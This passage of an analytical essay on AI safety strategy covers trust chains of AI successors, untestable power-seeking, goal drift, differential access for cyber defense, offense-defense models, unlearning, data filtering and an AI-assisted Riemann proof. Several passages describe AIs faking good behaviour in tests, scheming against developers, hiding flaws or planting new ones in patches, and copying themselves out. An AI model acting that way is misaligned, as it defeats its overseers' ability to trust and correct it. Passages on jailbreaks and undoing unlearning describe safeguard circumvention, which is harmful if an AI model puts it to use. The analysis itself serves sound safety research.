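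Such an AI would pass what Clymer calls the "god emperor test": it would keep democratic institutions in charge even if it had absolute power. Most humans would fail this test, and he doesn't think the first AIs that do research need to pass it. In his second story, developers start with an AI that they trust only on machine-learning projects that would take a human expert 12 months. They ask it to build an AI that they can trust on 24-month projects, then ask that AI to build one they can trust in other fields as well, and so on. The weaker AI could supervise the stronger one by having many copies of itself grade each piece of work. It could also test the stronger AI with forecasting questions about past events whose outcomes only the weaker AI knows. Clymer calls this a "basin of instruction following", in which partly aligned AIs build better-aligned ones.

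The book argues that a human-level AI couldn't solve alignment, and that people couldn't trust one smarter than humanity's geniuses. Clymer answers that a thousand copies of a one-year researcher might together be smarter than any genius, and that if the original was trustworthy, there is no obvious reason running more copies would make them want to take over. One reader objected that this assumes the original is trustworthy, which is the hard part to achieve, and that models at the time still cheated on one-hour programming tasks.

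The plan also works only if every step does. If each AI had an independent 95% chance of building a trustworthy successor, a chain of ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. The odds would be better if each AI were more reliable than the last, as Clymer hopes. But he admits that AIs may already be scheming against their developers by the time they can do hard research. His reply is a good argument against thinking disaster is nearly certain, but a weak reason to be confident that things will go well. He thinks the book's arguments are compatible with a probability of takeover between 10% and 90%.

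### The case that nobody can test

According to Carlsmith, the main difficulty in giving an AI safe motives is that developers can't safely test the case that matters most. They can watch how an AI behaves when it has no real chance to take power, but they can't see what it would do with a real chance without giving it one. This is Yudkowsky's point about having no second try, which *AGI Ruin* treats as the source of most of the danger.

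People make predictions of this kind about one another. Carlsmith says he can be confident, even before handing an acquaintance called Bob a butcher knife, that Bob would not stab him with it. But that confidence rests partly on long experience of other people with knives, and nobody has comparable experience of AIs with a real chance to take over. An AI that understood its situation might also behave well in tests to get that chance.

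Carlsmith divides the problem into four steps. Developers would have to get the AI to follow instructions in situations that are safe to test, make sure that it isn't faking, ensure that its good behavior carries over to dangerous situations, and give it instructions that rule out going rogue. He thinks the instructions may be comparatively easy to write, but that the other steps need significant scientific progress. Developers can put an AI through far more tests than an employer could give a person, and can change one detail at a time to find out what causes bad behavior. But fewer tests are safe as AIs become more capable. For example, an AI that is good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on most available computers.

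This objection is therefore most serious for the most powerful AIs. When an early AI has few ways to gain power, developers can test it in situations closer to the ones it will actually face, and limits on its options reduce the harm from a wrong prediction.

### Whether research could change the AI's aims

An AI that starts with good motives might not keep them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, discussed this with Soares in late 2022 and summarized the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. They imagined a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 that learns to imitate a human alignment researcher, Alice. Karnofsky chose this example because it seemed relatively safe, since Alice would not do anything terrible and a faithful imitation of her wouldn't either.

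Soares thought it would probably be dangerous anyway. When Alice reaches the limits of what anyone knows, she has no procedure to follow and has to ask herself what she is trying to achieve and why. An AI that can't do this will waste its effort, perhaps by reanalyzing parts of a network. One that can may change its aims, as people sometimes do when they think hard about what they want. It will also tend to notice and fix flaws that slow its work, which include flaws in its problem-solving but not in its restraint. Soares was about 85% confident in this view.

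Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely. In his view, the AI would only have to avoid obviously terrible acts, such as building and using a bioweapon, and a realistic amount of training might be enough. He also thought an AI could do very good alignment research without reflecting much on its own goals. Neither man had much direct evidence. Soares's confidence came largely from imagining in detail how training might go, and Karnofsky relied partly on his own understanding of creative work. Karnofsky suggested Soares should change his mind if AIs trained by roughly the methods of the time made the main contribution to impressive alignment papers without becoming dangerous. Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because he thought much of what people called alignment research was hopeless.

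The worry applies most to long projects in which the AI decides what to work on. If people choose the questions and the AI starts each task afresh, it has fewer chances to revise its aims or act on the revised ones.

### The same request from an owner and an intruder

An AI's good motives help less when the danger comes from the person giving it orders. Suppose someone asks a model to test a company's network for flaws and show which ones an attacker could use to get in. The network's owner and an intruder might send this request in the same words, and the model would need the same skills and write the same report for either of them.

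Suppose also that the model is disposed to help owners and refuse intruders. If it has only the words to go on, it can't tell them apart, so on average it will refuse the same share of owners as of intruders. If 1,000 such requests arrive and ten are from intruders, it can be sure of stopping those ten only by refusing all 1,000. A better disposition would not change this, because the model lacks information about the sender. It can ask whether the sender owns the network, but an intruder can lie. Better evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a check on the user's identity.

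An intruder can also split the job into questions that each look innocent. They might ask in one conversation how to find out what software a server runs, in another what flaws a certain version has, and in a third why a piece of code fails to connect. A student or network administrator might ask any of these. A human consultant who heard all three from the same stranger might become suspicious, but a model that doesn't remember its other conversations can't connect them.

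Some users don't hide what they want and use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that developers had a very hard time making models immune to jailbreaks, even though the models were capable of behaving well and developers could tell when they didn't. A model's good dispositions also may not last if someone steals its weights, because the thief can retrain it to stop refusing while keeping most of its skills.

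The danger from misalignment depends on what the AI itself will do. Suppose the owner of a computer system asks a model to test its security, and the model finds a flaw that would let it copy itself to a computer outside anyone's control. If the model is firmly disposed not to copy itself, it can act safely without knowing anything about the user. Good dispositions therefore protect better against misalignment than against misuse, so developers who rely on them still have to control who can use the model and protect its weights from theft.

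## The view that defenders can be given the capability first

Even if a model can't distinguish a network's owner from an intruder, its developer can check who its users are and give owners access first. By the time intruders get the same capability, the owners may have fixed the flaws it would reveal.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The idea is older than today's AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that governments could fully enforce a ban on any technology with large commercial value. He thought people had more power over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear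 and sensors should come before new biological weapons.

Of these, the gas mask should clearly come first, because it is not a weapon. Bostrom also considered advances that help attack and defense equally. He called them neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them and so gain a lead over their enemies. His argument therefore depends on who has a capability first when both sides can use it.

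Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments and funders in *Differential technology development* (2022). They would advance defenses against a risky technology, safety measures for it, and less risky substitutes. Their precedent is low-emission technology, which societies have favored to limit climate change. The method works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. They add that the method can still help when a harmful technology has already spread widely. Funding is one of their main tools, and it can help even when attackers and defenders share a capability. A government can pay people to fix flaws even though it can't make a model that finds them only for defenders.

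Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants technologies that are inherently more useful for protecting than for destroying, so that nobody has to assume that good people or good AIs are in charge. Air filters, for example, remove a new virus from a room before anyone has identified it, and they are hard to use in an attack. Buterin set out his view in a late 2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), explains the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

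Unlike a head start, this kind of advantage remains after attackers catch up. But many capabilities lack it, and Buterin distrusts central control as a remedy because those in control are often a source of risk.

The criticism he found most compelling was that there may be too little time. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, speeding up defenses won't be enough, and people will also have to slow the dangerous work. Although he is a leading supporter of defensive acceleration, he agreed that a slowdown may be needed and made two proposals. The first is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe, giving them a reason to secure it. If that is not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. For instance, large AI chips might stop working unless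 three international bodies signed an approval every week.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research group Forethought, applies the idea to uses of AI. One general model can support many applications, and people can influence which of them become good first. Forethought suggests collecting examples of good work for training, building tests that developers can aim at, giving chosen applications more computing power, and preparing institutions to adopt them. These steps might bring an application forward by only weeks or months, but when AI is improving quickly, that could be enough for a protective application to arrive before the danger it is meant to counter. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes the same principle for joint projects between governments.

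This work might speed up AI in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue that this risk depends on the application. They expect tools for automated negotiation to have little effect on the pace of AI progress because such tools are far from its core. Automating research in one field might help to automate it in others, which they would count as a drawback to weigh against the benefit. They also acknowledge that companies might soon build many of the same tools anyway, so they favor applications that the market neglects. They prefer speeding up good applications to slowing down bad ones because anyone can speed up an application without first getting everyone else to agree.

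Choosing which application to build helps least when the protective application is also the dangerous one, as with a tool that finds software flaws. The developer of such a tool has to decide who gets it.

### Letting defenders in first

In a differential-access scheme, a developer gives defenders a capability earlier than everyone else, or with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's access program for security work are examples.

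Supporters of differential access describe three levels of restriction for AI that is good at cybersecurity:

- **Promote access.** If the capability is fairly weak, the developer spreads it widely, perhaps by publishing the model, and helps defenders adopt it.
- **Manage access.** If it is stronger, the developer checks who its users are and lets trusted defenders do more than the public can.
- **Deny by default.** If it could give ordinary criminals the powers of a state, the developer admits only a few carefully vetted defenders.

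To choose a level, the developer first tests the model on several cyber skills. One scale, from the AI Security Institute, runs from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. The developer uses the highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5.

The developer then considers how much depends on each defender and how well that defender could use the model and keep it secure. The maker of a major operating system ranks high on both. A water utility is just as important to the people it serves but may have hardly any security staff, so it would need help as well as access. An independent security researcher may protect nothing vital but can find flaws in software that millions of people use.

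Under managed access, an operating-system maker might get the model with very few safeguards. A researcher could use it to write a demonstration exploit, but not to plan an attack on a named target. Members of the public would get a version that blocks most dual-use security work. The developer or a government could keep the most dangerous models to itself, use them to attack defenders' systems with their permission, and tell the defenders about the weaknesses it found.

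These schemes would be unnecessary if developers could release only the defensive skills. But most of the skills come in pairs:

| What an attacker does | What a defender does |
|---|---|
| Gathers information about a target | Watches for threats and keeps track of its own systems |
| Writes malware and attack tools | Writes and automates security tools |
| Uses tools for the routine steps of an attack | Runs security tools and controls |
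| Stays hidden during and after the attack | Detects intruders and responds to them |
| Gets in through a software flaw or by manipulating someone | Finds and fixes flaws, and builds software with fewer of them |

Some defensive capabilities are more useful to attackers than others. A model that spots intruders in a network's records mainly helps the defender, although an attacker could practice against it to learn what it misses. A developer could therefore release it much more freely than a model that finds flaws.

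Restricting access also disadvantages some defenders. Schools, hospitals and water utilities are already frequent targets, and few of them would be among the first users. If attackers get a similar model from elsewhere, those organizations will have to defend against it without having had any help from AI. This is a good reason to give access first to defenders whose work protects others, such as software makers, whose fixes benefit everyone who installs the update.

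### When more effort on both sides helps the defender

A head start is temporary, so it matters what happens once both sides have the capability. This depends on the offense-defense balance, which is roughly how easy it is to attack compared with defend. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use the term for things such as the amount of damage or the incentive to strike. It concludes that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it further toward defense either way.

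Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the balance changes when both sides invest more. They compared software to a long border. When armies are small, the attacker can gather its forces where the defender's line is thin, but a very large army can guard the whole border.

Their software model is about zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defender effort *D*, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Each side finds a random set of flaws, unrelated to the other's. The expected number of zero days that the attacker gets is

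min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The number of zero days the attacker gets is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and both sides put in equal effort. If each finds 100, the attacker gets 90 zero days, because the two sets hardly overlap. If each finds 500, the attacker gets 250, which is the most it can get. If each finds 900, the attacker gets 90 again, and if each finds all 1,000, it gets none. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

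Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They give four conditions that are together enough to produce it:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- With less investment, some points stay open.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missile defense probably does not meet the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them because they would get in one another's way. If both sides fire twice as many missiles, about twice as many hit the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later work, so their result is not evidence that biological defense would eventually win.

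They wrote that better automated tools would act like more investment on both sides, which would tend to help attackers before it helped defenders. But the flaws found by two automated tools may overlap more than those found by two human experts, which favors the defender, so they thought the short-term effect was unclear. In the long run, defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. That condition is demanding because people keep writing new software.

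There are other reasons to doubt that the advantage will eventually pass to defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the result matters only if organizations invest in defense. Leading technology companies can generally be expected to do so, but many other organizations may not. A later model, in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), compares how much an extra unit of AI investment helps the attacker and the defender. The defender can start with the advantage and then lose some of it, because the attacker's AI can undo part of what the defender's AI achieves, and there is more to undo as the defender invests more. This is nearly the reverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, so neither is a safe general rule.

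Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that a flaw stops being dangerous as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write and test a patch, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it.

### A worked example of a three-month lead

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a widely used system has 1,000 flaws, and that defenders with a new model find a share of them equal to

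1 − exp(−0.5*t*)

in *t* months. The search goes quickly at first and slows down as the remaining flaws get harder to find. A three-month lead lets the defenders find 78% of the flaws, or about 777.

The attacker then gets the same model and finds each remaining flaw with probability 0.01, independently of the others. If *m* flaws remain, the chance that the attacker finds at least one is 1 − 0.99^*m*.

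| Case | Flaws remaining | Flaws the attacker finds on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders patch 15% of what they found | 883 | 8.8 | above 99.9% |
| Defenders patch 80% of what they found | 378 | 3.8 | about 98% |
| Defenders have removed nearly all flaws | 30 | 0.3 | 26% |

Patching 80% of the flaws they find instead of 15% takes defenders a lot of work but hardly changes the attacker's chance of finding a way in. A longer lead would not solve the problem by itself, because if defenders still patch only 80% of what they find, 200 flaws will remain however long they search, and the attacker will still have an 87% chance. Even if defenders patched everything they found, they would need a lead of about seven months to get down to 30 flaws.

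If a single flaw is enough for a disaster, a lead helps only when flaws are fixed as fast as they are found and the defenders cover nearly everything. A lead helps more when harm depends on the number of flaws. Going from 883 to 378 remaining flaws cuts what the attacker finds by more than half, which would mean fewer victims if each flaw opened a different set of computers. The reduction would also help if an attacker had to combine several flaws to do serious damage.

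The example understates the risk to defenders in one respect. An attacker with the same model will probably find many of the same flaws, rather than a random selection. This helps defenders who have patched those flaws. But defenders who patched only 15% would have about 660 known, unpatched flaws, which are the ones the attacker's copy of the model is most likely to find.

### What can shorten or waste the lead

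A developer controls access only to its own model. Defenders lose their lead if a rival releases a similar model to everyone or if someone publishes the weights of one. Developers usually can't know beforehand how long the lead will last, so defenders may have only two months to carry out a plan that needs seven.

The leading developer may still have the better model after others catch up with its old one, and defenders could use it against attackers who have the older one. This works only if having the better model is enough to defend against the weaker one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a case where it might not be enough, in which a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. If a capability reaches a ceiling, the leader may also have hardly any advantage left.

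Bostrom described a real case from biology in which a defense that existed before the threat gave only partial protection. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed every unprotected mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions research suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

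In software, fixes can help attackers. When a company releases a patch, an attacker can compare the new version of the program with the old one and work out what the flaw was, and a capable AI makes this quicker. Everyone who has not yet installed the patch is then in more danger than before. A web browser that updates itself overnight may be safe the next day, but a hospital scanner might go unpatched for months because the hospital can't switch it off or must first check that the update won't break it. Defenders with early access can therefore leave the slowest organizations worse off for a time, unless the defenders also help those organizations install the patches.

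Access can leak as well. Someone may steal an employee's password, or an employee may misuse the model. Suppose that each organization with access has a 1% chance of a leak during the three months, independently of the others. With ten organizations, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 50, it is about 39%. Admitting more defenders therefore protects more systems but makes a leak more likely. Stolen weights are much worse than a stolen account, because a developer can close the account in minutes but can't take back the weights.

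### A misaligned model in a defender's hands

Checks on users don't protect against a model with aims of its own. Such a model could report most of the flaws it found but withhold one, or write a patch that fixes one flaw and secretly adds another. If its users let it respond to attacks on a live network, it might also have the passwords to take control of that network. Defenders with early access would also be using the model before people had much experience with it.

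Defenders can reduce the danger by restricting what the model can access. A model can search a copy of a program for flaws on a computer with no outside connection. People and other developers' models can check its patches before anyone installs them. These precautions take time, which shortens the defenders' lead. They are also harder to apply to a model that has to stop an attack in progress, since it needs access to the live network and may have to act before anyone can review its decisions.

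## The view that specialized models can supply the benefit without a general agent

A cybersecurity defender would have less to fear from a model that could only search code for flaws than from a general agent. Such a model couldn't secretly plant a new flaw in a patch, and it couldn't take over a network even if it found the passwords. Supporters of specialized models want AIs like this for as many dual-use tasks as possible.

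### Leaving out agency, breadth or goals

Karnofsky made an early version of this proposal in 2012, in a critique of the institute that later became MIRI. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver free to ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. A "tool AI" can be extremely good at working out what to do, but it isn't an agent because it reports its answer instead of acting on it.

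Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed limiting the breadth of each system's job. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of separate systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating documents or designing circuits, with bounded time and resources. Together they could do anything a general agent could, including developing new services, but no single system would be in charge of the whole. A service could still know a great deal, since even a bounded task like translation takes wide knowledge of the world.

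The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would remove goals. Their 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that tries to explain the world rather than change it or please anyone. One part produces theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. Another part uses the theories to answer questions. If *D* is the data, *T* a theory, *Q* a question and *Y* a possible answer, the ideal version would calculate

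P(*Y* | *Q*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *Q*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

where the sum runs over all the theories. The AI therefore takes account of theories that are probably false. Suppose one theory, with a probability of 90%, implies that an experiment is harmless, and another, with a probability of 10%, implies that it will cause an explosion. An AI that relied only on its best theory would call the experiment safe, but a Scientist AI would report a 10% chance of an explosion. Bengio and colleagues hope to use such a system for research, and also as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the probability of serious harm is too high.

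All three proposals leave people, or some other system, to decide what to do with the answers. Even if a Scientist AI is built without goals, anyone could turn it into something like an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal of their own and then taking that action.

### Why tools might lose to agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs would not stay competitive with agents. Part of his argument is commercial. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so a trading firm that used one would lose to a firm whose AI made the trades itself.

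His other argument is that agency makes an AI more intelligent. An AI that can choose what data to collect, which calculation to run next and how long to think about each part of a problem will learn more than one that can't. So even a developer who wants only good answers has a reason to let the AI take actions to find them.

This is a strong argument about what the market will produce, but it doesn't show that tools are useless. A government that wanted help with vaccines might accept slower work in return for less risk. Choosing calculations is also a much more limited kind of agency than trading or sending emails. A chess program searches millions of moves but can't affect anything outside the game. Gwern's argument is strongest where defenders have to keep up with someone who uses an agent, as they might during a cyberattack.

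### A model with no plans can still be useful for misuse

People who favor specialized models often claim both that a narrow model lacks the plans and drives that would make it dangerous if misaligned and that it lacks the knowledge that would make it useful to a malicious person. The first claim can be true even when the second is false.

Specialized models can also be dangerous. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals with a program that designs molecules for new drugs. The program normally penalizes molecules that it predicts will be toxic. When the researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead, within six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and new molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic than known chemical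 weapons. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, which would be a difficult step for a real attacker. But the program had no plans, couldn't deceive anyone and had no information about people, and its users could still misuse it by making a small change.

The proposals of Karnofsky, Drexler, and Bengio and colleagues mainly address misalignment rather than misuse. A tool AI would give a terrorist good advice if its developers hadn't made it refuse, and a Scientist AI that understood disease well enough to help with vaccines would also understand how to make a disease worse. Developers would have to remove knowledge as well as agency to reduce misuse through specialization.

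### Removing knowledge after training

Developers can try to remove knowledge of a subject from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues published a set of test questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and an unlearning method called RMU. The method scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text on a hazardous subject and is designed to leave its activity on other text unchanged. It lowered scores on the biology and cybersecurity questions to nearly the level of guessing.

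Later that year, Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous abilities of a model trained to forget them by training it further on just ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject. That suggests the method had hidden the knowledge rather than deleted it.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this idea more directly. They took facts that can't be guessed from one another, applied unlearning to all of them, and then retrained the model on some of them. If the model also got better at the others, it must have kept them in its weights. For facts from pre-training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights of such a model can therefore probably undo the unlearning with little effort.

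### Leaving knowledge out from the start

The alternative is to keep the knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They first searched the data for suspicious terms, which takes little computing, and then applied a classifier, a small model that sorts text, to the documents containing those terms. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats but showed no noticeable loss of ability in unrelated fields.

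O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. This was more than ten times better than existing safeguards that developers add after training. The protection is not permanent, because the attack used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, and an attacker with more data and computing power could retrain the models much more.

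Filtering also failed to stop the models from using hazardous information that appeared in the prompt. They could still read and reason about the facts that the filter had removed. Someone who already had the right scientific papers could paste them in, and a model with a search tool might find them itself. This is a serious limitation for research, because a useful research assistant has to read papers published after its training.

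Neil Rathi and Alec Radford later made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens rather than whole documents (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, January 2026). Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, they reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering also worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered model was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. This is encouraging, though their models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

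Another method directs the hazardous knowledge into a chosen set of weights during training, so that developers can delete them afterward. Igor Shilov and colleagues reported in late 2025 that restoring the knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as after RMU. In principle, a developer could use one training run to produce a full model for vetted scientists and a safer one for everyone else.

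These methods suit subjects where the danger lies in specific facts that few documents contain. Some makers of genome models have similarly excluded viruses that infect humans from their training data. Hacking is harder to filter. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general understanding of software, and a model that has learned enough about code to fix it may work out exploits for itself, even if documents about them are removed from its training data.

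### AlphaFold and problems that people have already defined

AlphaFold is the best evidence that specialized models can do important science. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict the shape from the chain. AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 laboratory-measured shapes and from comparisons between related proteins. In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished shapes, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Its developer, DeepMind, later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of the people behind it, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

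AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures without being able to hold a conversation or plan an experiment. But people had already chosen the problem, reduced it to a clear input and output, agreed on how to score an answer and spent decades collecting examples. Barnett and Gillen's "hard tasks" are hard largely because nobody has done this preparation for them. AlphaFold's success is therefore good evidence that specialized models can take over well-defined steps in science, but weaker evidence that they can decide what the steps should be.

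### What kind of system proved the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics seems another promising field for safe, specialized AI. In a 2022 online discussion, one writer suggested that whether an AI can do a task safely depends mostly on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The writer thought a safe system could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, because the problem is isolated, though difficult. In the writer's view, founding a billion-dollar company would probably take a dangerous system.

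Another participant pointed out that a chess program is safe because its developers can fully describe the set of positions it searches. A general AI that knows about the outside world is not confined in this way, even if someone asks it only to play chess. Bostrom had made a similar point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing equipment to prove the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

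On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Claude is a large language model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*), not a specialized theorem prover, and its family includes Mythos Preview, the model that found the OpenBSD flaw. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and guided the work to a situation where they might work again. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line."

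In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because the proof took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. That fits Alpöge's account, in which a person chose the direction and a general model did much of the hardest work.

Anthropic has described how Claude worked on an earlier result, from August 2026. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and otherwise contributed little beyond encouragement. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, further instances of Claude that each worked on part of the job. They ran 2,400 commands, did thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work.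 Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from 41.6%.

This is much closer to Gwern's prediction than to Karnofsky's tool. Claude decided which calculations to run and used the results to decide what to do next. Although the problem was isolated from the outside world, Claude had access to that world through the subagents, which downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new.

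Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is a transcript of one subagent's work over three and a half hours, during which it made 53 tool calls but never used the network. The Claude that coordinated the project had told it to develop a particular idea. The subagent found that the idea led nowhere, then got a result by a route its instructions had not suggested. This is some evidence that developers could cut an AI off from the internet during the creative part of mathematical research. It also suggests that a general model remains general when given a narrow assignment.

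The writer in 2022 was right that AI could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis without a catastrophe. But a general model did the work, so the proof isn't a success for specialized models. It also doesn't show that a specialized model would have failed, because nobody has run that comparison and companies have put far more money into general models. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports a number theorist's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A specialized prover would have needed broad knowledge of mathematics, but perhaps no knowledge of people or politics.

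It is also unclear how far this kind of ability extends. Williams suggests that it may not reach much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including improving AI. Even if Williams is right, an AI that was superb only at mathematics and coding could still be dangerous in two of the four jobs, cyber defense and AI research.

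### Safety from checking the answer

People could use this proof without trusting the system that helped to write it. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean code rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the right statement and had run the proof through several independent checkers. They ran the checkers on an exported copy that could not execute anything, in case the original code was malicious.

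This kind of safety comes from the form of the answer, so it doesn't require a narrow model. If a general AI can output only a proof, and a simple program can check that proof, the AI has little opportunity to deceive anyone about the result.

The method depends on having the right statement to prove. Experts had already written the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and examined the wording carefully. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a vaccine to be safe or for an AI not to seek power, and writing one for AI might be most of the work of solving alignment. The checkers also don't monitor what an AI does while it looks for the proof, so an AI with a network connection could break into a computer on the way to a correct proof.

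### Which jobs people could divide

Biodefense is probably the easiest of the four jobs to divide. One model can predict protein shapes, another can look for unusual patterns in hospital data, and scientists already know how to combine such results. Some of these models could be misused, but none would need to plan.

Cyber defense is harder to divide among specialized models. Separate models could find flaws, write patches and test them, but each would need a good understanding of software, and the one that finds flaws would be dangerous if attackers obtained it. The models that companies now offer for security work are mostly adapted from general ones. During an attack, a person or system also has to combine the evidence and respond within minutes.

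In AI research, specialized models could write code, run experiments and check proofs. Deciding which experiments matter is harder for a specialized model, because it depends on the results of all the other experiments. Strategic advice may be the hardest task to divide, because a good adviser has to weigh economics, law, military force and personalities together. A specialized model could still supply parts of it, such as the probability that a sanction will reduce a country's exports.

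If there is no general agent to join the parts, people have to do it, and that limits how much time they save. Suppose people must do a share *h* of a project themselves and AI does the rest *s* times as fast as they could. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

Suppose AI works 100 times as fast as people. If people using specialized models still have to do 20% of the work, the project goes about five times as fast as it would without AI. If a general agent reduces their share to 2%, the project goes about 34 times as fast. Making the specialized models faster would hardly help, because even with instant answers, the project could go only five times as fast while people still did 20% of the work.

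A fivefold gain would still be enormous for vaccine research. It might not be enough for alignment research if other developers were using general agents to build stronger AI. Anyone who wanted the larger gain could put a general agent in charge of the specialized models, but that would bring back much of the danger they had tried to avoid. The agent could use a flaw finder and a toxicity predictor even if its own training had taught it nothing about either subject.

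## Cyber defense: who gains when AI finds software flaws

Cyber defense is the best available test of whether defenders benefit from getting a dangerous capability first. Since early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have each given selected defenders models that are very good at finding software flaws, and there are now several months of figures on what happened to the flaws found.

### Which steps need an attacker's skills

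Removing a flaw takes several steps, and some need much more offensive skill than others. Finding the flaw is the same work for attackers and defenders. Both read the code or feed the program unusual inputs, looking for a place where it misbehaves.

The defender then has to work out whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. The surest way is to write an exploit, so this step needs the most offensive skill. It is also hard to skip. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it is good at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks tested the model and found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix. If a model couldn't do this, people would have to do more of the sorting.

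Writing a patch mostly requires understanding what the program is supposed to do, so that the fix removes the flaw without breaking something else. Deploying the patch requires people who are willing and able to install it, but no offensive skill.

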